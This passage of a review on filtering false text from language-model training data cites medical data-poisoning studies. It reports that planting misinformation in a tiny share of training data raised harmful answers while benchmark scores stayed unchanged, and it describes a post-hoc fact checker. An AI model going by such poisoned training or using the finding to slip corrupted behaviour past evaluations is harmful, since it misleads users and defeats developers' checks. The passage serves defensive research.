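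A system can also check answers after the model has written them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, compared models' statements with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, the check's precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was not harmful. A legal version would need the same kind of dated record that a claim checker for training data needs.

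Other repairs may have worked less well in medicine. Amplyfi's *Data Poisoning*, a company blog post, reports that better prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning were not enough to stop a deliberately corrupted model from producing misinformation. The post is secondhand and gives no figures for this point, so it is weak evidence against the German result, which came from ordinary models and carefully selected statutes.

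### Filtered and unfiltered models compared

No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared their accuracy on governance facts or legal questions, or their political slant. Mohri and colleagues compared prediction loss and general benchmark scores. Ye and colleagues compared factual recall, and the model trained on less text did better, but their method didn't separate true statements from false ones.

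The closest result on false statements comes from a medical experiment in which Alber and colleagues put misinformation into 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, which suggests that removing even a small amount of fluent false text can be worthwhile. However, the researchers planted the text deliberately and measured harmful medical advice, so the result may not apply to errors such as a wrong legal deadline.

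The models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who relied on such scores to choose between a filtered and an unfiltered dataset would have seen no reason to remove the misinformation.
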